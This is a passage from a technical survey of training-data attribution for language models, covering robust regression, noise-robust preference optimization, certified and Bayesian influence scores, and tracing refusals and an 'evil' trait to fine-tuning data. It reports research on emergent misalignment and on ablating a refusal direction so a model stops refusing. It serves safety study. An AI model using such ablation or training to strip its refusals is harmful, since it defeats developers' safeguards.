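Finding that best half requires a search over groups of examples, much like finding the most influential set. There are about $3\times10^{30}$ ways to choose 53 points from 105. Practical programs start from several small random groups, each just large enough to determine the coefficients. From each group, they fit the model, keep the $h$ examples with the smallest residuals, refit to those, and repeat. The search works best if at least one starting group contains no bad data. If 30% of the examples are bad, a 99% chance of drawing at least one clean group requires about 25 draws for five coefficients, 5,800 for 20, and 260 million for 50. Refitting can still lead to a good fit from some groups that contain bad data, but the program isn't guaranteed to find the best half.

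Least trimmed squares also wastes good data. If the noise is normal and $h$ is half the sample, its efficiency is about 7%, so with 10,000 clean examples it is about as precise as least squares with 700. *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression* (Yohai, 1987) avoids most of this loss by combining the two approaches. An *MM-estimator* starts from a fit with a high breakdown point, uses its residuals to estimate the noise, and then runs an M-estimator whose $\psi$ is *redescending*, meaning that it returns toward zero for large residuals. The breakdown point stays at 50%, and the efficiency on normal data is high.

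The result depends on the starting fit. From a slope of 1, the point at $(100,0)$ has a residual of −100 and gets no weight, so the line stays where it is. If the same procedure started from the least-squares slope of 0.0099, the line would also stay there. Even a good start doesn't remove all bias. *MM Estimation*, part of the documentation for the commercial statistics program SAS, warns that outliers can still distort the final estimate considerably without making it break down.

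All of these methods assume that the model cannot fit the outliers and the ordinary data at once, but a large language model often can. A network with more parameters than examples may fit every label, including the wrong ones, and then no residual stands out. The 50% guarantee therefore does not apply to fine-tuning, though stopping training before the model has learned the bad examples may have a similar effect in practice.

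### Changing the model or changing the estimate

Robust weights in the training loss produce a different model, whose attributions do not explain the original one. In the example with one point at $(10,0)$, Huber's estimator gives a slope of 0.90, and deleting that point raises it to 1. The influence function predicts this change of 0.10 exactly. But deleting the same point raises the least-squares slope by 0.50. A developer who deployed the least-squares model but computed attributions on the robust one would underestimate the point's effect by a factor of five.

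Comparing the two models is still informative. Rousseeuw recommended running least squares and a robust fit side by side. If they agree, one can trust the least-squares result, and if they don't, the robust residuals show which observations are responsible. A developer could likewise fine-tune one model normally and another with robust weights. If only the first refuses the balloon question, the examples with low weights are natural candidates for a retraining test on the original recipe.

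We can also weight examples in the Hessian used by the influence formula, without changing the fitted model. An outlier inflates the Hessian and so lowers its own influence score. One way to apply the weights is to keep the least-squares residuals but multiply each example's contribution to the Hessian by its Mallows weight.

| Odd points | Predicted rise in slope, plain Hessian | Predicted rise, weighted Hessian | True rise when all are deleted |
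|---|---|---|---|
| One at (10, 0) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Five at (10, 0) | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| One at (100, 0) | 0.0098 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The weighted estimates are much closer, even for the group of five, because the weighted Hessian contains less of the curvature that would disappear with the outliers. They are worse for single deletions, since each of the five points would score 0.11, over three times its true leave-one-out effect of 0.033. The weights change every score by the same factor when there is one coefficient, so the ranking stays the same, but with several coefficients the ranking could improve or worsen.

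### Preference training with wrong labels

Recent experiments on language models mostly put the weights in the training loss, and many use *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, raising the probability of the reply an annotator preferred relative to the one they rejected. If the model gives probability $p$ to the recorded preference, the pair's gradient has a factor of $1-p$, as in logistic regression, so the factor is close to its maximum of 1 when $p$ is near 0.

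*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that DPO and four of its variants are not redescending. The paper's alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the factor in the influence function by $p^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma=2$.

| Probability of the recorded preference | DPO factor | Hölder-DPO factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
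| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.148 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Pairs whose labels the model confidently contradicts lose nearly all their influence, and pairs near the boundary now have the most. The proof also assumes that the gradients of the replies' log-probabilities are bounded, so it covers wrong labels but not extreme inputs.

Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the preferences in a multilingual collection of conversations and used it to fine-tune two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the smaller model's reply to the reference reply 63% of the time after Hölder-DPO and 58% after DPO. For the larger model, the figures were 65% and 60%. They also applied Hölder-DPO to Anthropic's unaltered HH collection of human preferences, and it estimated that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Removing the suspect pairs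 improved every training method, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

Many of the removed pairs concerned requests that a model should refuse, and often both replies supplied the information, so the annotator had no good option. Dropping such pairs probably loses little, since neither reply shows the model how to refuse, but the experiment measured general preference and did not report refusals separately.

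Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for each comparison while training the model. They take the probability of the recorded label to be

$$w\,p+(1-w)(1-p),$$

so a weight of 1 trusts the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, and repeated each run with three seeds. A separate reward model compared the replies to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels, so 50% means equally good.

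| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DPO corrected for the known flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The protection is impressive, but it doesn't come from finding the wrong labels. The reliability weights flagged only about 30% of the flipped comparisons, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At a flip rate of 10%, roughly three out of four flagged comparisons were correctly labeled, so a low weight is weak evidence that a particular label is wrong. PLC-DPO, an earlier method that mixes each label with its reversal, spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped comparisons and did just as well. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, so some of the gain may come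 from fitting all the data less aggressively, or from reducing the effect of errors already in the original labels.

These experiments also test a different problem from the one outliers cause in attribution, since thousands of random flips weaken the training signal. A handful of extreme examples can redirect it. *Winsorized* DPO, one of several variants that *PORT* (2026) reviews, comes closer to addressing this by limiting the influence of outlying pairs. *PORT* objects that such methods give each pair a single weight, even though only some of its tokens may be causing the problem.

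### When the rare example is the right one

The main objection to robust training is that it may discard what the model most needs to learn. If a fine-tuning set contains one refusal about an unusual hazard, such as extracting the radioactive material from old smoke detectors, and no similar examples, a robust estimator would treat that refusal as an outlier.

Downweighting does the most harm when an example has no substitutes. The earlier regression illustrates this if the coefficient used only by Welsh requests stands for the hazard instead. With a label of 1 and a small penalty, a single example brings the coefficient to 0.91. If a robust method gives that example a weight of 0.1, the coefficient falls to 0.50, and with a weight of 0.01 it falls to 0.09. With 50 such examples, a weight of 0.1 on each would still leave the coefficient at 0.98.

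Feldman and Zhang made the classic case for keeping such examples in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They estimated how much each training image affected a network's predictions on that image and on test images. The networks had memorized outliers and mislabelled images, but also images that significantly improved accuracy on visually similar test images. Feldman and Zhang concluded that when data have a long tail of rare cases, accuracy depends on being able to memorize labels, especially for under-represented groups. Their evidence came from image classifiers, and a language model already trained on a wide range of text may need fewer examples of a rare hazard. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) defended keeping preference pairs in which one reply is only slightly better than the other, which filters also tend to discard.

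A point's weight should arguably depend on both its rarity and the reliability of its label. Robust regression has long used a version of this rule. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) recommends removing points that have both high leverage and large residuals from a least-trimmed-squares fit. This would keep the point at $(10,10)$, because the line through the majority predicts its label, and remove the point at $(10,0)$.

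This rule can still fail in the smoke detector case. If the other training data are mostly harmless questions about household electronics, the majority pattern predicts a helpful answer. The correct refusal then has a large residual, just like a mistaken refusal to explain how to boil an egg, because the residual measures only how much the label differs from the pattern in the other examples.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu proved how little a single label can settle. Suppose we knew the true log-odds $d$ of the preference and thought a flip as likely as not. The best possible guess about whether the label was flipped would still be wrong with probability

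$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

which is 12% when $d=2$ and 50% for a tie. To identify every flip among 20,000 comparisons, the log-odds would have to be around 10 throughout. Borderline requests are nowhere near that.

Collecting more labels helps much more than refining the weights. Suppose a fifth of the flagged refusals are mistakes, and reviewers work independently and err one time in ten. If two reviewers both confirm the smoke-detector refusal, the chance that it is a mistake falls from 20% to about 0.3%, and the developer can restore its full weight or add similar examples. If both reject a refusal, the chance that it is a mistake rises to about 95%, and the developer can rewrite the reply to keep the request in the training set with the right answer. A second opinion would add much less if the reviewers shared a misunderstanding of the policy, because they would make the same errors.

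## How stable is an attribution ranking?

An attribution ranking can change when the training data change slightly, when developers retrain the model, or when they use a different attribution method. In language models, the choice of method probably matters most, since rankings based on gradients hardly correlate with those based on text embeddings. Averaging over several training runs reduces the variation from retraining. For small changes in the data, researchers can now calculate guaranteed limits on how far a score will move, but only for a simplified model that keeps the trained network fixed.

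### Intervals for nearby data

Data-dropping checks look for a few examples whose removal reverses a conclusion. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) instead calculates how far a score could move under any small change to the data. It puts an interval around each score, which should contain the score computed from any data set within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the original. If the intervals of two training examples don't overlap, no change within that distance can reverse their order, and the pair counts as certified.

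The distance between two data sets here is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance one would have to move the examples to turn one set into the other. Moving 1% of the examples by 5 units each gives a distance of at most 0.05. Let $S(u)$ be the rate at which a score changes as we add weight on data at point $u$. If $S$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit that $u$ moves, then moving the data by an average of $\epsilon$ changes the score by at most about $\epsilon L$. The interval is therefore

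$$\text{score} \pm \epsilon L .$$

For models whose loss has a single minimum, $S$ has two parts, because extra data at $u$ changes the Hessian and also shifts the fitted parameters, which changes the gradients of both the training example and the query. Earlier work left out the second part, according to Li, Li and Chen. Deleting one of $n$ examples moves the data by at most the largest distance between two possible examples, divided by $n$. An interval with at least that radius should therefore contain the influence score recomputed after any single deletion. This guarantee is approximate in practice because the result ignores terms of order $\epsilon^2$ and the algorithm estimates $L$ only from pairs of training examples.

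### Why ordinary distance fails in deep networks

For neural networks, Li, Li and Chen use the TRAK score, which compares the gradient features $\phi$ of a query $q$ and a training example $z$:

$$\phi(q)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z),\qquad Q=\frac1n\sum_i\phi(z_i)\phi(z_i)^\top+\lambda I .$$

The matrix $Q$ is the covariance of the features, with a small constant added to the diagonal. Its inverse gives the most weight to directions in which the training examples vary least, so a tiny movement along one of them can change the score a lot.

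Suppose two features have variances of 1 and 0.0001, and the query and a training example both have the feature values $(1, 0.01)$. The score is $1/1+0.0001/0.0001=2$. Raising the example's first feature by 0.01 raises the score to 2.01, but raising its second by the same amount raises the score to 3. Both changes are the same size in ordinary distance, so the interval has to allow for the one that moves the score more. In the image classifier that Li, Li and Chen tested, the largest variance was about 271,000 times the smallest.

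Their solution is to measure distance relative to the variation in each direction:

$$d(z,z')=\sqrt{(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))^\top Q^{-1}(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))}.$$

In the two-feature example, the first change now has a length of 0.01 and the second a length of 1. Both raise the score by 1 per unit of distance, so the fragile direction no longer makes the bound extremely large.

The test used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a ResNet-18 network already trained on other photographs. Training changed only the network's final layer, which has 5,130 parameters.

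| Distance | Bound on how fast scores change | Ranking pairs certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $7.71\times10^7$ | 0% |
| Scaled by feature covariance | $1.01\times10^6$ | 68.7% |

The two percentages are guarantees against different changes. In the two-feature example, a radius of 0.01 lets the second feature move by 0.01 under the ordinary distance but by only 0.0001 under the new one. The new intervals are narrower partly because the new distance excludes large movements in the fragile directions. That is reasonable if future data will vary in the same ways as the present data, but less so if an attacker might add deliberately unusual examples. The improvement also depends heavily on the data. The bound fell by a factor of 76 with 50,000 images and by a factor of 3,015 in a test with 5,000.

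### Self-influence and the width of the interval

The central theorem of Li, Li and Chen bounds the rate of change under the new distance by

$$L\le 2\sqrt{s(q)}\,\sqrt{s(z)}\;R,\qquad s(z)=\phi(z)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z),$$

where $R$ is the largest value of $\sqrt{s}$ among the training examples. The quantity $s(z)$ is self-influence, with the feature covariance in place of the Hessian, and it has the same form as leverage. Extra data at a point $u$ changes the score mainly through the product of two other scores, the one between $u$ and the query and the one between $u$ and the training example. As $u$ moves, that product can change no faster than twice $\sqrt{s(q)}\sqrt{s(z)}\sqrt{s(u)}$, and $R$ is the largest value of the last factor. The paper's abstract describes self-influence as equal to the rate of change, but the theorem proves only an upper bound.

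We can compare the width of the interval with the score itself, which equals $\sqrt{s(q)}\sqrt{s(z)}$ times a cosine. Dividing the half-width by the size of the score gives

$$\frac{2\epsilon R}{|\text{cosine}|}.$$

An outlier with $\sqrt{s}=10$ and a cosine of 0.1 gets the same score as an ordinary example with $\sqrt{s}=1$ and a cosine of 1, but its interval is ten times as wide. A high score that comes mostly from gradient length is therefore less certain than the same score from a closely related example. Because $R$ is a maximum, one extreme example also widens every other example's interval.

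Li, Li and Chen also used self-influence to find errors. After they corrupted 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the top 20% of images by self-influence contained 94.1% of the wrong labels. A reviewer who checked those 10,000 images would find about 4,700 errors and 5,300 correct labels. They explain this result with the theorem, but the residual explains it more simply. Their implementation uses the gradient of the loss as $\phi$, and this gradient is large when the model's prediction is far from the label. Ordinary leverage depends only on the inputs, so it could not detect a wrong label on an otherwise typical image.

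More fundamentally, the guarantee covers only how the TRAK scores would change if the covariance changed while the trained network and its features stayed fixed. Retraining could move the network to a different minimum, and Li, Li and Chen acknowledge that local gradients cannot predict this. A certified ranking may therefore be stable and still wrong about which deletion would change the model's behavior most.

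Unusual queries can have enormous self-influence, so the algorithm caps it at twice the largest value in the training data. The cap makes the interval narrower than the theorem requires, so the guarantee no longer holds for the most unusual queries, although Li, Li and Chen call the cap conservative.

### When the same data produce different models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) accounts for random differences between training runs by making the prediction target the distribution of the behavior function over many runs. An example is influential if removing it changes that distribution.

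Removing a training point can change how much a model's output varies between runs, even if the average stays the same. In a small regression, removing one point shifted the average output most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the output vary much more between runs. Suppose every run produces a model that refuses the balloon question half the time. Without a certain training example, half the runs might produce models that always refuse and the other half models that never do. The average refusal rate would still be 50%, so a score for the average effect would be zero, but a developer who trains only one model would notice the difference.

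Randomness also helps explain why influence scores can look useless when researchers compare them with retraining. Like Bae and colleagues, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the predicted and actual effects of deleting a single training point had a correlation near zero in individual runs. After they averaged over random seeds, the correlation was very strong, so they concluded that the leave-one-out effect is noisy rather than broken.

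To see how strong this effect can be, suppose the true effects of different deletions have a standard deviation one-tenth that of the noise in one retraining.

| Retraining runs averaged per deletion | Correlation for a perfect prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |

A low correlation with single runs is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method, but it does show that the scores don't reliably predict the result of one new run.

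Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because removing one example can change which batch each later example falls into, and small differences may grow until training produces a different model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence scores to choose 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose removal should improve an image classifier. Choosing them by the average score over ten models raised accuracy more, on average, than making a separate list for each seed.

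### Influence functions as a limit of training

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reach the same formula by *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight through every training step. Let $r_t$ be the effect on the parameters after $t$ steps, per unit of weight removed. Averaged over the random choice of batches, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes it to

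$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The first term shrinks the earlier effect in directions where the loss curves upward. The second adds the push that the example would have given at this step. If training settles at a minimum, $r$ stops changing when $Hr=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, so

$$r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

which is the influence function for removing the example.

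Different training runs can end at different minima. Shifting each finished model by its own $r/n$ approximates the collection of models that training without the example would produce. An influence function computed on one model is therefore a single sample from a distribution, and a ranking based on that model can easily reflect the peculiarities of its run.

The proof assumes that training continues, with shrinking steps, until the model settles at a minimum. It also does not establish the effect along directions in which the loss is flat. In a regression predicting concrete strength, predictions from influence functions and unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Fine-tuning often stops after one or a few passes through the data, when the two methods could still differ considerably.

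### How much do rankings vary between runs?

Some rankings are fairly repeatable, as Paulo and colleagues found in their bad-advice experiments. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which attributes the behavior of models for tabular data to their synthetic pretraining tasks, reports a stability of 0.85 for influence scores across seeds and checkpoints, compared with 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for representation similarity. Grouping the tasks by the mechanism that generated them raised the stability of influence scores to 0.91, probably because similar tasks can swap ranks without changing the group's total.

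*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also found highly consistent rankings across seeds for the training data behind induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. Induction heads may be an unusually easy case, because they are a well-defined mechanism that many training texts help form.

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training examples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested two scores for identifying the generated replies that taught a behavior, one based on direction and the other only on magnitude. Across three runs with identical settings, only the magnitude score beat chance in the first, only the directional score did in the second, and both did in the third. The directional score appeared to work on the second run's first set of replies, separating those that taught the behavior from the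 rest with a score of 0.624, where 0.5 is chance, but this fell to 0.526 when the researchers generated new replies from that run's model.

The choice of prompts used to define the behavior also adds noise to the ranking. Habibi and colleagues fitted weights to 75 internal features to explain when a model refuses. When they changed the sample of 2,000 prompts, lists of the five most important features from different samples shared two to four features. The signs of the weights agreed for 77% to 80% of the features, so conclusions about the direction of a feature's effect were more reliable than its rank. Habibi and colleagues recommend using more prompts.

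### Bayesian influence functions

Another approach samples many versions of a model without retraining it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, consider parameter settings close to the finished model, giving more probability to those that fit the training data well:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big).$$

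The *Bayesian influence function* is a covariance over these settings:

$$B_f(z)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big).$$

A training example $z$ gets a positive score for refusal if the settings that fit it better also tend to refuse more. The formula is exact for the sampled distribution. Extra weight on $z$ makes settings with a high loss on $z$ less likely, so the average of $f$ changes at a rate equal to the negative covariance between $f$ and the loss on $z$.

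This avoids inverting the Hessian. When the loss is roughly quadratic and the settings stay close to the finished model, the covariance reduces to the ordinary damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. In the example of nine measurements of 10 and one of 110, the covariance with $\gamma=0$ gives the outlier a score of 9, the same value the influence function predicted for deleting it. In a network, the covariance can also capture effects that a first-order formula misses.

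Kreer and colleagues draw the settings by taking small gradient steps with random noise added, while the term in $\gamma$ pulls the model back toward its starting point. At each draw, they compute the loss on all the training examples and queries they want to compare.

Kreer and colleagues then used the linear datamodeling score to test how well Bayesian influence predicts the results of retraining on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with a small image network and five repeats of the whole procedure. Bayesian influence matched EK-FAC within the margin of error. It did slightly better with smaller data sets and slightly worse with larger ones, and both methods beat TRAK and plain gradient similarity. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, Bayesian influence did worse than EK-FAC. They blame the difficulty of sampling parameters in language models.

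For the largest Pythia models timed, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries. The comparison did not include retraining tests at that scale, so it does not measure accuracy there. In the image experiments, EK-FAC was about five times as fast as the Bayesian method, and its initial computation matters less as the number of queries grows.

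Bayesian influence only partly addresses randomness in training. All the samples come from near one finished model, so they can't show what a new run would do if it ended at a different minimum. The results also depend on $\gamma$ and the amount of noise, and there is no established rule for setting them.

### Do different methods agree?

*From Behavior to Provenance* notes that two attribution methods can each give nearly the same ranking every time and still disagree about which examples matter.

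Schoenegger and Roth measured this disagreement for language models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026). They fine-tuned seven models of up to eight billion parameters on five data sets and applied 12 methods to 1,000 random documents from each set. The methods fall into four families, depending on whether they compare gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

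They first compared the full rankings. Only the embedding-based methods agreed closely with each other, and the rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. They then tested whether the difference between two documents' scores under one method could predict which of the two another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Methods compared | Accuracy on pairs |
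|---|---|
| Same family | the only comparisons consistently above 0.75 |
| Shared words and embeddings | the only cross-family pairs above 0.65 |
| Other cross-family pairs | mostly above 0.5, but no higher than 0.65 |

Even among gradient-based methods, agreement depended on the data. On a general instruction data set, gradients adjusted for the Adam optimizer predicted the order given by Hessian-adjusted scores only 56% of the time, 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other data sets.

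Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods may agree on pairs of documents even when their full rankings barely correlate. But the pairwise test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that exactly reverses another's ranking would count as a perfect predictor of it. For any single query, two rankings that order 75% of pairs the same way have a Kendall rank correlation of 0.5. High pairwise accuracy with a negligible average correlation thus suggests that the methods agree on some queries and reverse each other on others. A developer who replaced one method with the other could end up deleting examples that discourage the behavior.

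The documents each method ranks as most similar give some idea of why the methods disagree. Word-based methods often matched repeated prompt templates, while gradients and embeddings grouped replies with similar structure. Three methods, based on gradients, internal states and embeddings, often placed safety refusals near statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the subjects were unrelated. If gradients and embeddings both select such examples for a refusal, their agreement might reflect a shared form of reply rather than a shared cause.

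Schoenegger and Roth did not test which methods predict retraining best, so their results can't show which ranking is right. Luo and colleagues used Bayesian influence as a second estimator alongside classical influence. They computed it for each original reply and its rewritten version, using the same sampled parameters for both so that sampling noise would affect the two scores alike.

### What to ask of a ranking

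A developer should first ask for an interval. If a certified interval doesn't apply, they can compute the scores on several trained models and report the range of each example's rank. An example that ranks between 1st and 5th in every run is a much better candidate than one that ranks 1st in one run and 400th in the others.

The number of seeds behind the ranking matters for the same reason. Five or ten runs are enough to reveal an example that reached the top by luck, and averaging ten independent scores cuts the noise between runs by about two-thirds. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of one example takes far more runs. If that effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, a developer needs about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to reduce the standard error to half the effect.

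Finally, a second method should give a similar list, with more overlap than expected by chance. For Kim and Kim's 1,280 fine-tuning examples, two unrelated lists of 20 would share only about 0.3 examples on average, so an overlap of five would be well above chance. Agreement is stronger evidence if the methods come from different families, since two gradient methods may both favor the same long document. But different families disagree so often that a lack of overlap doesn't show which list is wrong. Removing each list's examples separately and retraining with several seeds would show which list better predicts the change in behavior.

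## How should a refusal or a value be attributed?

To attribute a refusal, a developer should score training examples by their effect on the difference between refusing and complying, and combine the scores over several prompts. The developer should then remove whole groups of high-scoring examples and retrain the model. Experiments on refusals support using a contrast and removing large groups, while most of the protection against outliers comes from regression. Values are harder to attribute because their causes seem to be spread thinly over the training data.

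### Why a single reply is a poor target

The simplest behavior function is the log-probability of one reply, such as the model's refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Its gradient is a sum over the reply's tokens, and so is the gradient of each training example. Gradient similarity therefore adds up a contribution from every pair of tokens, one from each reply. In the network's output layer, that contribution is

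$$(h^\top h')\,(e_r-p)^\top(e_s-p'),$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the two tokens, $h$ and $h'$ are the model's internal states just before them, and $p$ and $p'$ are its predicted probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The vector $e_r$ has a 1 in the position for token $r$ and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the model gave each of the two tokens a probability of 0.2 and spread the rest thinly. The second factor is then 0.64 if the tokens are the same and about zero if they differ. Examples that use the reply's words in similar contexts therefore score high, whatever they are about.

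In one test in *Concept Influence*, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Influence functions traced the reply mainly to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

The words that refusals share are usually a stock apology. Kim and Kim checked the public collection behind their safety examples and found that most of its refusals open with a refusal statement and then give a reason, so "I can't help with that" would match most of them.

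### Contrasting refusals with answers

The log-odds of refusal are a better target. Let $P$ be the total probability of all the replies that refuse. Differentiating the log-odds gives

$$\nabla\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p(r)\mid r\text{ refuses}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p(r)\mid r\text{ complies}\big].$$

A developer can therefore sample many replies to the prompt, sort them into refusals and answers, average the gradients of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Whatever the two groups share mostly cancels out, as in the contrast between better and worse replies that Paulo and colleagues used. Refusals in different words all count toward the same average. If the model refuses every time, the developer has to write the answers, and the result is only approximate.

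This contrast still gives higher scores to any example that makes the model refuse more in general. A developer who wants the model to keep refusing the question about blowing up a house could use the log-odds of refusing the balloon question minus the log-odds of refusing the house question. An example that raises both equally would score zero. This is a natural extension of the method, but it is not established.

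Using a fixed phrase takes less compute than sampling replies, but the phrase needs checking. Habibi and colleagues report that "I can't" accounts for about 88% of refusals in their labelled data, but its log-probability was higher for a refused prompt than for an answered one in only about 76% of comparisons.

### A direction that stands for a trait

*Concept Influence* replaces the reply with a direction in the model's internal activations. Let $a(x,\theta)$ be the activations at one layer when the model processes a text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction that stands for a trait such as "evil". The behavior function is $v^\top a(x,\theta)$, which is large when the activations point along $v$. With the same signs as before, the influence of training example $z$ is

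$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x,\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The text $x$ still affects the score, because it determines how the activations respond to the parameters. But an example no longer scores higher for making the exact words of $x$ more likely.

Two approximations avoid computing parameter gradients. If we treat the Hessian as the identity matrix, the chain rule turns the score into $-v^\top J_xJ_z^\top g$. Here $J_x$ and $J_z$ describe how the activations on the query and on the training example change with the parameters, and $g$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. If we also treat $J_xJ_z^\top$ as the identity, the score becomes $-v^\top g$. Since $-g$ points toward activations that would make the training reply more likely, *Projection Difference* replaces it with the activations on the training reply $y$ minus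 those on the model's own reply $y'$. *Vector Filter* uses only the activations on $y$.

| Method | Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | gradient of a reply's loss | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | gradient of $v^\top a$ | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | $v^\top[a(y)-a(y')]$ | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | $v^\top a(y)$ | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods don't include approximating the Hessian. Replacing $-g$ with a difference in activations is a heuristic, since the two may point in different directions. Neither approximation takes the other training examples into account, so near-duplicates can't lower one another's scores, but the scores also can't show whether an example is redundant.

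### Filtering for an "evil" direction

*Concept Influence* used four fine-tuning sets that can cause emergent misalignment: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to GSM8K school math problems. Half of each set was harmless. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set, scored the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, and retrained. A language model then rated how evil the retrained model's replies were, from 0 to 100.

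On all four sets, removing examples ranked by Concept Influence changed the evil score more predictably than removing those ranked by ordinary influence functions. The two rankings correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the sets, so the choice of target changed the order considerably. Averaging over the five most evil replies instead of using only the worst one made little difference.

Training on the full insecure-code mixture produced an evil score of about 1, and training on only the top-scored examples raised it to about 10. Part of this increase may come from removing the secure code, which made up half of the full mixture. Training on a random subset of insecure examples, equal in size to the top-scored subset, would show how much the ranking adds beyond that. Paulo and colleagues, whose data contained only bad advice, also found that a small top-scored subset was more harmful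 than the full set, so the effect probably does not come entirely from removing harmless examples.

The low-compute methods did well on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful replies resemble the behavior the judge scores. They did worse on the math mistakes. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. For example, one wrong solution doubles the number of clips a girl sold when it should halve it. Nothing in that reply looks evil, so its activations are unlikely to point along $v$. Any harm must come from how training on it changes the parameters, which the low-compute scores don't measure.

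Vector Filter nevertheless performed best on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. The researchers ranked the English conversations by how little they should contribute to the evil trait and fine-tuned a Qwen2 base model on the safest ones.

| Training data | Capability (MTBench) | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | about 0.5 |
| Safest 5% by Vector Filter | 67 | 0.8 |
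| All | 67 | about 2.3 |

The model trained on a twentieth of the conversations was as capable as the one trained on all of them, and its harm score was about a third as high. Some of that difference may come from less training, since the base model's harm score started at 0.5.

These results concern an "evil" direction. A refusal direction needs its own check, because a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without controlling whether the model refuses. Habibi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in Llama-3.2-3B by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. The direction at layer 7 separated the two kinds of prompt best, but the model still refused 56% of harmful test prompts after they removed it from the activations. Removing the direction at layer 10 eliminated the refusals, and adding it made the model refuse 94% of harmless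 prompts. They tested only 16 prompts of each kind, but the difference is large.

### A fitted policy for refusals

Habibi and colleagues then built *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which uses a small regression model of the refusal decision as the attribution target. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once, supplied 75 features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Let $X$ hold the strength of each feature on each test prompt and $Y$ the log-probability of "I can't". Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, gives the policy

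$$W=U^{-1}X^\top Y,\qquad U=X^\top X+\lambda I .$$

A fine-tuning example can change this policy in two ways. It can change how strongly the features respond to the same prompts, $\Delta X$, or how likely the model is to refuse them, $\Delta Y$. To measure both, the researchers took a single training step on each example separately. To first order, the policy changes by

$$\Delta W\approx U^{-1}\big[X^\top\Delta Y+\Delta X^\top(Y-XW)-X^\top\Delta X\,W\big].$$

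The first term is the effect through refusal probability, and the other two are the effects through the features.

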